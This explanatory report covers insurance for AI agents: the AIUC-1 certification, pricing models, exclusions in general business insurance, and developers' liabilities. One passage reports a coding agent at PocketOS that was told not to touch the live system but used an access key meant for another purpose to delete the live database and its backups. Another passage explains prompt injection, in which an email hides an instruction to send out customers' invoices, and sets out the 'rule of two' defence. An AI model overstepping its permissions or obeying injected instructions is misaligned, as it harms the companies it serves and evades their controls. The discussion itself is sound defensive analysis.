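Waymo's cars had driven 25 million miles without a driver before Swiss Re compared their claims with those of human drivers. Most AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as rebooking a flight, have no comparable record. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) uses tests instead. It has written a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for companies whose agents meet it. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

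Most public information about AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, its auditors and the companies it certifies, all of which gain if buyers trust the certificate.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The standard's 51 requirements fall into six areas and break down into 130 controls. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, half of the controls are mandatory, and whether the rest apply depends on what the agent does. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

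| Area | Examples of what a company must do |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | Have outsiders attack the agent, and block actions it has no permission to take |
| Safety | Send high-risk answers to a person for review |
| Reliability | Guard against hallucinations, and have a third party test the safeguards |
| Accountability | Log what the agent does, and write plans for three kinds of AI failure |
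| Society | Prevent people from using the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm |

AIUC-1 is more specific than most AI standards. For hallucinations, it prescribes safeguards such as filters that check answers against source documents, and the agent has to pass outside tests. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. This comparison comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for AIUC. The paper discloses the conflict of interest and acknowledges that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the alternatives and changes more often.

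Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. According to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps fix them. AIUC then attacks the working system with thousands of simulated requests, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. A second firm audits policies and procedures, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

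The certificate lasts a year, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and can revise the standard just as often. Repeating the tests addresses one weakness of testing before release, which is that an agent can change the day after it is tested. AIUC has not published what happens to a company that fails a quarterly test, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing.

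### What ElevenLabs went through and what it bought

On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with insurance based on AIUC-1. Its customers had set up more than three million voice agents on its platform, for work such as customer support and sales. Before the company got the cover, its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs describes the result as confirmation that the agents are robust, but its announcement doesn't include the number of failures or the pass mark.

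Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. With no failures in 5,835 tests, an insurer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,900 similar attacks would succeed. For a single category, with an average of about 417 tests, that limit would be about 1 in 140. To turn these rates per attack into expected losses, the insurer must also know how often people attack the agents, which was also unknown for Claude Mythos Preview.

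The tests also can't cover three million agents, each with its own instructions, data and connections to other software. ElevenLabs estimates that agents on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification, and its customers can then certify their own. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it did so in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. It might have been quick because ElevenLabs had already built in much of what certification requires, or because the process requires little of a customer.

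The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). One example is a loss caused by an agent giving a caller the wrong information. AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million for each insured company, about the most any standalone AI policy currently provides. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include the company's own limit, premium or insurer. A single $50 million limit spread across all three million agents would be about $17 per agent.

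AIUC's closest competitor is probably Armilla, the startup that tested MKIII's loan model. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* covers other people's financial losses from an AI system's errors, including hallucinations. Armilla says the limit is $25 million and that insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, back the policy. Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while licensed insurers usually pay the claims. Mindgard reports that AIUC works the same way and that its partners include the insurer Beazley.

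### Pricing an agent from its test results

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, sets out how an insurer might price such a policy:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)*

Suppose a bank wants to insure a voice agent that answers 500,000 calls a year. The values below are invented.

| Term | Where the insurer gets it | Value for the bank |
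|---|---|---|
| Severity | Past incidents, or the cost of the same mistake by an employee | $400 per costly error |
| Probability | Tests on typical calls | 1 error in 2,000 calls |
| Exposure | Usage records, ideally from the company that supplies the model | 500,000 calls |
| System | The agent's independence and safeguards | × 0.8 |
| Sector | Mistakes cost more in finance than in stock control | × 1.5 |
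| Accumulation | The chance that one fault affects many customers at once | × 1.2 |

The first three terms give 250 errors a year and an expected loss of $100,000, which the three adjustments raise to $144,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin has to cover them too. With a 40% margin, as in the retailer's example, the premium is $240,000.

Charging by usage makes cover affordable for light users. A bank using the same agent for 50,000 calls would pay $24,000. The paper also recommends discounts for safeguards, citing cyber insurers' discounts of up to 25% for excellent security and nuclear insurers' practice of varying premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

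The adjustments are much harder to justify than the first three terms because insurers have few claims to base them on. If each of the three adjustments could be wrong by 25% in either direction, the bank's premium could be anywhere from about $101,000 to $469,000. The insurer might also count the same safeguard twice. If the bank's hallucination filter was on during the tests, the rate of 1 in 2,000 already reflects it. Removing the discount would raise the premium to $300,000.

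The paper also distinguishes tests on typical calls, which estimate how often an agent fails, from deliberate attacks, which help show how bad a failure could be. The thousands of attacks in AIUC-1 are mostly useful for the second purpose. A bank whose callers rarely attack its agent would learn little from these attacks about how often the agent makes errors on ordinary calls.

The accumulation charge is the most uncertain term. Three companies supply more than 80% of the foundation models that businesses use, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers. For now, the paper recommends excluding losses from foundation model failures, such as hallucinations. With this exclusion, a policy that covers hallucinations might pay only when the insured company's own software caused the false statement. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't mention any exclusions.

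### Pricing from an agent's activity records

An insurer could also look at what an agent does after release. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices each task from the agent's log, which lists the files it read, the commands it ran and the payments it made. Fixed rules score each action on factors including how hard it is to undo, how much damage it could do and how clearly the agent is responsible. The score for irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an agent that only reads files scores zero.

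The rules then combine the score with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. When the insurer bears the whole loss above the deductible, the formula is roughly:

*expected claim = chance of a loss × share attributable to the agent × insured part of the loss*

Suppose an agent's work on a customer database has a 1% chance of causing $60,000 of damage, the rules attribute 90% of the damage to the agent, and the deductible is $10,000. The expected claim is 0.01 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $450. If the agent runs the same commands on a disposable copy of the database, the expected claim is close to zero. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) similarly argues that the authority a company gives an agent should be a main factor in the price of cover, because the same model is far more dangerous in a payment system than as a drafting tool.

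Xu and colleagues tested their method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 logs from real coding agents.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Average pricing error on simulated tasks | $17,700 with one price per product, $569 with activity logs |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of real coding tasks | 72% lower when the logs triggered checks before risky actions |
| Share of real coding tasks sent for review | 18.8%, against 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection |
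| Expert review of 300 of the rules' loss estimates | Accepted 295 unchanged |

No insurer had a set of settled claims for AI agents, so the same rules supplied both the losses and the information behind the prices. The small error of $569 therefore shows only that the prices fit the rules, and real claims could differ greatly from both. Xu and colleagues present the results as a way to compare policies, not as rates an insurer could charge. In a separate test on 5,000 coding logs, their risk score rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

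In the simulation, better pricing alone left the worst losses unchanged, and only checks before risky actions reduced them. The method requires an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent can do so many things that the insurer can learn little about its next task from its past ones.

### A weakness that a design change removes

Suppose a company has an agent that reads incoming emails, looks up customer records and sends replies. An attacker emails it a question with a hidden instruction to send back every customer's invoices. The agent may obey, because language models don't reliably distinguish text they should only read from instructions they should follow. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

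An attacker can use the agent to steal the invoices only if it takes input from strangers, has access to private data, and can send data out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a version of this principle, the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of the three abilities. The rule treats sending data out and making important internal changes as one ability, because an injected instruction could also delete the records.

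A filter that looks for suspicious instructions gives weaker protection. If it stops 99.9% of attacks and an attacker tries 500 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39%, assuming the attempts are independent. A filter could therefore do very well in certification tests and still fail against an attacker this persistent.

Suppose the email agent has a 2% chance each year of a leak that would cost the company $3 million. The expected loss is $60,000 a year, and insurance would cost about $100,000 if insurers pay out 60% of premiums. The company could instead cut off the agent's access to customer records, let it answer general questions using public help pages, and pass 5,000 account questions a year to staff. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, that would cost about $17,000 a year. It would also keep customers' invoices private, whereas an insurance payment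 would not undo a leak.

With 100,000 account questions a year, the staff would cost about $333,000, and the company might prefer to keep the agent's access and look for another ability to remove. If the company needs all three abilities, it will have to rely on filters and perhaps insurance. The rule of two also doesn't prevent hallucinations, since an agent can invent a refund policy without an attacker.

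### Proving a claim

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder said this took nine seconds. PocketOS had told the agent not to touch the live system, but the agent found an access key meant for another purpose and used it.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show what a company might need before it can pass such a loss to an insurer. The paper scores three things from 0 to 3: whether technical controls limited what the agent could do, whether records show what it did, and whether the company has insurance for that kind of loss. It considers a risk ready for transfer if it scores at least 2 on all three. PocketOS gets 0 for control because an instruction that the agent can ignore does not count as a limit.

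Leung and colleagues list five questions that an outsider should be able to answer from the records, without relying on the company's own account. The table applies them to a voice agent that promises a caller a refund the company does not owe.

| Question | Evidence for the refund claim |
|---|---|
| What state was the system in? | The model version and instructions in use that day |
| What shaped its behavior? | A recording of the call and the policy document the agent retrieved |
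| What controls and permissions applied? | Whether it could issue refunds, and up to what amount |
| What did it do? | The words of the promise and any payment it made |
| How did this cause the loss? | Proof that the caller relied on the promise, and what the company paid |

Companies that rent their models may not hold all of this evidence, so they need contracts that require suppliers to keep records and hand them over. Privacy law also limits how long companies can store recordings of customers.

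The evidence matters even more if the policy excludes failures of the foundation model. An investigator might have to put the caller's question to the model without the company's software and see whether it makes the same mistake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that such an exclusion is effectively unenforceable without detailed logs, and that few claims will be large enough to justify such an investigation.

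Leung and colleagues chose the passing score of 2 themselves and have not yet tested whether different reviewers would give the same scores. A score of 0 for control doesn't mean that an insurer would refuse to pay, since ordinary policies often cover careless employees. But good records should make claims easier to settle, and AIUC-1 requires activity logs, so a certified company could benefit even if its agent made as many mistakes as before.

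### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

The case for AIUC-1 depends on certified agents causing fewer or smaller losses than they otherwise would. There was no claims evidence that they do when Xu and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, because no records of settled claims for AI agents existed yet. Zhu also found little public loss data. The first policy dates only from February 2026, so the lack of data doesn't count against the standard.

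It could take years to find out whether certification reduces claims. Suppose 4% of companies with uncertified agents have a claim each year and certification halves that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an insurer would need to track about 1,100 certified and 1,100 uncertified companies for a year. Even then, certified companies might have fewer claims only because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. A better comparison would be between companies that got the certificate and similar companies that wanted it but had to wait.

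AIUC could provide weaker evidence much sooner. It retests agents after their developers have fixed the gaps it found, so it could run the same attacks both times and publish both failure rates. A large drop would show that the process improves agents, at least against those attacks. AIUC could also check whether agents with worse scores later have more incidents.

The main historical argument for AIUC-1 rests on Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. In 1996 it introduced a standard for a device that detects dangerous electrical arcs, and the American electrical code began to require the device in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. That is a fall of 27%, but much else about homes changed in those 23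 years. AIUC-1 is also voluntary, whereas the code made the device compulsory.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors. The company seeking the certificate chooses one of these auditors and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. An auditor that fails too many clients may lose business to one that promises a quick and easy audit.

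AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC, which gives it a reason to be strict that ordinary certification bodies lack. But if Mindgard is right that AIUC earns commission while a licensed insurer pays the claims, AIUC's stake is smaller than it sounds. At a hypothetical 15% commission, AIUC would earn $36,000 from the bank's $240,000 premium. If the bank made a $5 million claim, the insurer would pay it, and AIUC would lose future commission and perhaps a bonus for low losses. The insurer has a much stronger reason to want strict tests, so buyers should ask whether it reviews the results itself.

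It is practical for the audited company to pay because it controls access to the agent and gains most directly from the certificate. If its customers had to pay, each would prefer to let another buy the audit. AIUC also has a conflict of interest because it helps the company fix gaps and later tests its own advice, but that help may prevent more harm than the test does.

Most of these advantages would remain if the insured company paid for the audit but did not choose the auditor. The insurer could assign the auditor and add the fee to the premium. A lenient auditor would then have to answer to the party that pays the claims. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself recommended that "functionally independent" staff review financial institutions' AI systems, and that qualified outsiders do so where an institution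 lacks that independence.

### Licensed verifiers

Under another proposal, the government would license independent verification organizations, which would write their own standards and test products that companies submit voluntarily. If a product passed, the law would presume that its developer or deployer had taken proper care. The government could revoke the license of a verifier that did poor work.

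Connecticut adopted a pilot of licensed verifiers in 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has praised the model in a paper, but Fathom, which originated the model, sponsored that paper. Fathom also employs one of the contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

The threat of losing a license gives a verifier a reason to resist pressure from its clients, but only if the government can tell when a verifier is too lenient. Companies that choose and pay their own verifier will still have a reason to prefer a lenient one. The legal presumption also makes it harder for injured people to win compensation. As with the insulin software, payouts could fall even if injuries don't, so Connecticut would have to compare failures as well as claims in verified and unverified products.

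## The 2026 AI exclusions in general business insurance

Few companies have a policy written for AI, like the one ElevenLabs has. Most rely on ordinary business insurance, and many of those policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses. This is called silent cover, and a claim under it may or may not succeed. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives examples of claims that might. Directors and officers insurance may cover the claim when investors sue a company for overstating what its AI can do, and cyber or property insurance may replace income lost when an AI logistics system fails.

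Silent cover is awkward for insurers because they haven't charged for it and know little about how much of it they have given. In the Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey, most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data", as quoted by CSIS. An insurer that doesn't know which customers use AI can't price their AI risk, but it can exclude that risk from every policy.

### The three standard endorsements

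Most American businesses have commercial general liability (CGL) insurance. It pays when the business injures someone, damages their property, or commits a "personal and advertising injury", such as defaming a competitor. Many insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional endorsements (pages that change a policy's terms) for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them. The examples in the table are invented.

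| Endorsement | What it removes | A loss the insurer could refuse to pay |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | A customer follows the retailer's AI assistant's advice on using a heater and burns down a house |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | An AI-written advertisement falsely accuses a competitor of fraud |
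| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, under separate cover for products and completed work | A ladder designed with generative AI collapses after sale |

The retailer would still have cover for the fire with CG 40 48, but CG 40 47 would remove cover for both the fire and the advertisement. It would also remove cover for the rare $50 million injury claim, the kind of loss the retailer most needed to insure. The cheap refund errors were never covered, because a CGL policy doesn't pay for purely financial losses.

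The endorsements define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can produce "content or responses", such as writing, pictures or code. This clearly covers a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers the factory's inspection model, which only accepts or rejects parts. A court might have to decide whether "reject" counts as a response. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) uses a similar vision system to explain insurers' worry that one badly adjusted system can let through thousands of defective units.

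The words "arising out of" matter just as much. A contractor might ask a chatbot how much weight a deck can bear and do everything else without AI. If the deck collapses because of that answer, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. The contractor would have a much better case if the chatbot had only written the invoice.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* calls the first "absolute" AI exclusion. Berkley wrote it for directors and officers (D&O) insurance, errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes, and fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage benefit plans. The exclusion applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, not only generative AI.

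Because of the word "alleged", even companies that don't use AI could lose coverage. Liability insurers usually pay for a customer's defense even when the accusation is false. Suppose a client sues an architect over a faulty design and wrongly alleges that a chatbot produced it. The architect wins after spending $200,000 on lawyers. The insurer would normally pay most of that under an E&O policy, but with Berkley's wording it could refuse because the client alleged the use of AI.

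The exclusion also applies to a company's failure to recognize AI content made by someone else, and to the company's AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sue a director for supervising AI badly, the director could therefore lose cover for that lawsuit, even if the supervision was good.

Courts have not yet settled how broadly either kind of wording applies. American courts generally interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favor, but the word "alleged" is clear. Policyholder Pulse, a law firm's blog for insurance buyers, suggests that some exclusions would make the cover illusory for certain customers, which would give those customers another argument against the exclusions.

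### How many policies have an exclusion

An insurer usually has to file a new exclusion with each state's regulator before using it there. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count of the filings for AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, made by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. There had been none in mid-2025.

| Figure | What it counts |
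|---|---|
| More than 60 | Property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS |
| 4,078 | State-level records of generative AI exclusions, in 49 states and Washington, D.C. |
| 2,369 | Those records already in force, so that the insurer could use the exclusion |
| Unknown | Policies that contain an AI exclusion |

The number of filing records is weak evidence of how many policies carry an exclusion. An insurer that files one form in 50 places creates at least 50 records, and might then attach the form to a million policies or to none. A later article by Rosanes (2026) is headlined *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. That may well be true, but the number the article gives is the same 2,369 filing records, which can't confirm it. The count also leaves out insurers in the specialty market, which don't need state approval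 for their forms.

The news site The Information reported in April that states had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", a trade group for insurance agents, cites an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%, as found by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. Insuraviews looked at filings from January 1 to April 21, and regulators had probably not yet ruled on many of them, which would explain the lower approval rate. Its figures imply that regulators approved at least 97% of the filings they had ruled on. They rejected the few others for reasons such as overly broad wording and missing definitions.

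An insurer that has approval to use an AI exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG has permission to exclude generative AI but has said it has no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The Big "I" calls an approved form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer might use only for its riskiest customers.

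Exclusions may appear first in the upper layers of a company's insurance. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews found were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the main policy's limit. Suppose a company has a $1 million CGL policy without an exclusion and a $10 million umbrella policy with one. If its chatbot causes a $5 million injury, the CGL insurer pays $1 million and the company has to pay the other $4 million itself, although it thought it had $11 million of cover.

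### Exclusions for AI agents

According to Insuraviews, some insurers now name autonomous agents in their own definitions of generative AI. ISO's definition probably includes most agents anyway, because it depends on what a model can do, and an agent built on a language model can write text even when it is making a payment or deleting a file.

For most agent failures, though, a CGL exclusion changes little, because the policy wouldn't have covered the loss anyway. An agent that sends money to the wrong account injures nobody and damages no physical property. The coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database wouldn't count as property damage either, because standard CGL policies don't treat electronic data as property. Exclusions in cyber and E&O policies matter more to companies that use agents.

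Insuraviews expects AI exclusions to split into two types in 2026 and 2027. Some would exclude all AI, while others would keep cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an outsider can audit. An agent with detailed logs and limited permissions would be a natural candidate for cover under the second type.

### Air Canada's chatbot and the Arup fraud

Whether insurance covers an AI-related loss depends heavily on the type of policy, as two cases show. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after flying. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what appeared on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. That year, criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate senior executives of Arup, a British engineering firm, and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million.

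The table shows how typical policies without AI exclusions might respond. It doesn't describe the two companies' actual insurance.

| Policy | Air Canada | Arup |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | No, because the passenger lost only money | No, because the firm lost its own money |
| Errors and omissions | Possibly, above the retention | Unlikely, because no client is claiming for bad work |
| Crime | No | Possibly, if it covers employees tricked into making payments |
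| Cyber | Unlikely, because nobody broke into a system | Possibly, if it includes that kind of fraud |

CG 40 47 would make no difference in either case, since general liability insurance wouldn't have paid anyway.

An airline's retention would be far above 812 dollars, so Air Canada would have paid the passenger itself even with the best E&O policy. The exclusion starts to matter if the chatbot repeats the mistake. Suppose it misleads 10,000 passengers and the airline owes each of them 812 dollars, or 8.12 million in total. With a retention of 1 million, an E&O insurer that treated this as one claim would pay 7.12 million. The insurer would pay nothing if the policy had Berkley's exclusion, or if the retention applied to each passenger separately.

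In the Arup case, the insurer and the firm might first argue over whether a transfer made willingly by a deceived employee counts as theft. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects that kind of dispute. Leung and colleagues add another possible dispute, over whether an AI-generated message is a "direct" communication under a crime policy. Cover for such fraud may also have its own lower limit. If that limit were $1 million, the firm would lose $24 million even under a policy with no AI exclusion.

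If the crime policy did have an exclusion, the outcome would depend on whose use of AI it applied to. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an actual policy that applies to the use of generative AI "by the 'insured'". The criminals used the AI in this case, so that wording should not affect the claim. An exclusion for anyone's use of AI would probably defeat the claim. Berkley's exclusion is for other types of policy, but it could matter if a listed company suffered the same fraud and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. The directors could then lose their cover because of the failure to recognize AI content.

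### What insurers say they cover

In a May 2026 study, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, giving 1,430 combinations. They found no relevant public position for 969 of them. The other 461 divide as follows.

| Position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative (expressly covered) | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

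The 52.7% figure is an upper bound on visible affirmative cover because the researchers coded insurers' public statements rather than their contracts. If an insurer's website named hallucinations, they counted hallucinations as covered, even though the policy might contain conditions that rule out most claims.

The shares also depend on which products the researchers chose. Fourteen of the 26 are affirmative AI products and only six are exclusions. Each counts equally, so a startup's policy with a handful of customers has the same weight as an ISO form that any American insurer can adopt. The researchers also coded the ISO endorsements cautiously, as excluding only three of the 55 threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's exclusion. If they had read ISO's wording as broadly as Berkley's, the affirmative share would have fallen to 49% and the excluded share risen to 26%, assuming the 36 extra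 combinations had previously been coded as having no position.

Counting exclusions across types of insurance can overstate how far insurers have retreated from AI risks, because a company needs only one policy that covers a given risk. An analysis adapted from work by the broker Aon, which the Geneva Association published and CSIS cites as a picture of the retreat, compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But if each of the 14 risks were fully covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 combinations would still be marked as excluded. Discrimination by a hiring tool, for example, remains insurable under employment practices insurance, and nobody would expect a property policy to cover it.

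Neither count measures how well the cover matches the losses companies suffer. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products affirmatively covered it. Seven covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents. But public records probably miss most drift, because losses like those Munich Re paid when its customer's fraud-detection model failed during COVID were unlikely to make the news.

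### The claim that 90% of exposure is silent

A much-repeated figure suggests that silent cover is far more common than the 27.5% in the study. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* says that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI-related risks is in silent cover, and credits "a recent report". Rosanes identifies the source as *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 paper led by AIUC, and gives a narrower version, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI *agents* may be in conventional policies that were never designed for them. The broader version extends the claim to all AI and omits "may".

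Leung and colleagues' percentage counts combinations of threats and products, while AIUC's concerns the amount insurers could have to pay. A high figure for AIUC's measure is plausible because hardly any companies have bought agent insurance, but a precise one is much harder to defend because insurers collect so little data on which customers use AI. AIUC also sells the alternative to silent cover, so it gains if the figure alarms insurers and their customers.

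### Whether the exclusions will slow adoption

CSIS argues that an activity nobody will insure is effectively banned for many companies, because businesses often refuse to deal with suppliers that lack insurance. Its main example is the 2012 sanctions, in which the United States and Europe cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

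The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a tanker without insurance can't dock, while a retailer whose CGL policy excludes generative AI can still show customers that it has a CGL policy and can still run a chatbot. Contractors' use of AI has also grown while the exclusions have spread. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, in which 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% the year before. That doesn't refute CSIS, since many contractors may not know about the exclusions and a large uninsured loss could still frighten them. But CSIS's evidence is mostly about what insurers have filed, not about companies that gave up using AI as a result.

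By contrast, the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that silent cover already pays for much AI liability and that affirmative cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from tiny beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts to consider each kind of harm separately, so that difficulty insuring one kind doesn't affect the law on another.

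The first half of Sharkey and Abraham's (2025) argument relies on silent cover and has become weaker, because each exclusion that an insurer attaches removes some of that cover. A version of their essay was ready in November 2025, two months before the ISO endorsements became available. The second half has held up better, as the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. However, CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, so Sharkey and Abraham could be right about the market in the 2040s even if CSIS is right about 2027.

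Insurers have their own reasons for excluding AI risks. Lam argues that an underwriter who can't exclude a new risk may refuse to insure the customer at all, so the exclusion can preserve cover for ordinary accidents. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that CGL insurers don't model or price AI risks at all. Insurers can also point to a 978% increase in the number of US lawsuits involving generative AI between 2021 and 2025, according to data from Testudo, which itself sells AI liability insurance.

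Those lawsuits justify a narrower exclusion than CG 40 47. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that most AI litigation so far concerns intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Little of it involves bodily injury or property damage. CG 40 48 excludes the part that general liability insurance might cover, but does not exclude bodily injury. The argument for excluding bodily injury as well is that losses could accumulate. One faulty model could hurt thousands of people at once, and the insurer would have no record from which to estimate the chance.

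Competition may limit how broadly insurers exclude AI risks. McMullin thinks broad exclusions could make a policy hard to sell, and that some insurers will instead charge extra to cover AI risks. John Doyle is chief executive of the broker Marsh, whose clients would lose cover under such exclusions. He has called for a more nuanced approach and warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

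### Who can win cover back

CG 40 47 makes no exception for careful companies, so the retailer that spent $50,000 on checks loses the same cover as one that spent nothing. The careful retailer still benefits from having fewer accidents, but its policy doesn't cover the ones that remain.

Good risk management can help before the insurer attaches the exclusion. Underwriters often decide case by case, and Haynes Boone says the wording is negotiable. A large retailer could use its test results and logs to ask for CG 40 48 instead of CG 40 47, or for an exception covering its assistant. It could also buy separate cover. The insurer Beazley now asks about AI governance before insuring a company, and AIUC requires certification.

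This evidence is expensive to produce, and the cost doesn't shrink much for a small company. Suppose outside testing and record-keeping cost $30,000 a year. That might seem cheap to a retailer facing a possible $50 million claim, but a contractor who uses a chatbot for estimates and has annual revenue of $300,000 would spend a tenth of it.

The contractor may also be unable to replace the lost cover, since Trades Coverage found no standalone product from a state-regulated insurer that restores it. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026, so the gap may narrow. Until it does, a homeowner injured by the collapsing deck could win in court and still go unpaid if the contractor has no money.

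A small company can take some useful precautions at little cost. The contractor could stop asking chatbots about structural loads, the most dangerous use, and record which jobs involved AI and for what. If a deck collapses on a job where the chatbot only wrote the invoice, that record would help show that the injury didn't arise out of AI. It would help less against an exclusion for "alleged" use.

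Keeping a list of AI uses also protects the rest of the policy. Insurers have begun asking about AI on application forms, and Stoel Rives' *AI and Insurance* warns that a wrong answer could let the insurer rescind the policy (treat it as if it had never existed). The person filling in the form often doesn't know that colleagues are using AI. If the contractor answers "no" but an employee pastes measurements into a chatbot, the insurer might try to avoid paying for a ladder accident unrelated to AI.

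## OpenAI and Anthropic: liabilities larger than the insurance available

The contractor with the chatbot may be unable to buy back cover for AI losses. The companies that build the largest models can buy some cover, but far less than they might owe.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. One person disputed the figure, according to Dawn's *OpenAI, Anthropic eye investor funds to settle AI lawsuits* (2025). OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits from The New York Times and a group of authors. These could lead to billions of dollars in damages, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT were also suing the company.

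Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said that insurers broadly lack "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Capacity means the money insurers are willing to risk on one kind of loss. Insurers have more than $300 million, since a large company can buy billions of dollars of property cover, according to CSIS. Kalinich explained that they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer that covers a developer probably also covers many of the developer's customers, so it could face claims from all of them over a single faulty model.

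### Anthropic's copyright settlement

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites. It was to pay $300 million when a judge gave preliminary approval, $300 million at final approval, and the rest in two later payments with interest (Abrams, 2025). The first payment alone would have used up a policy the size of OpenAI's.

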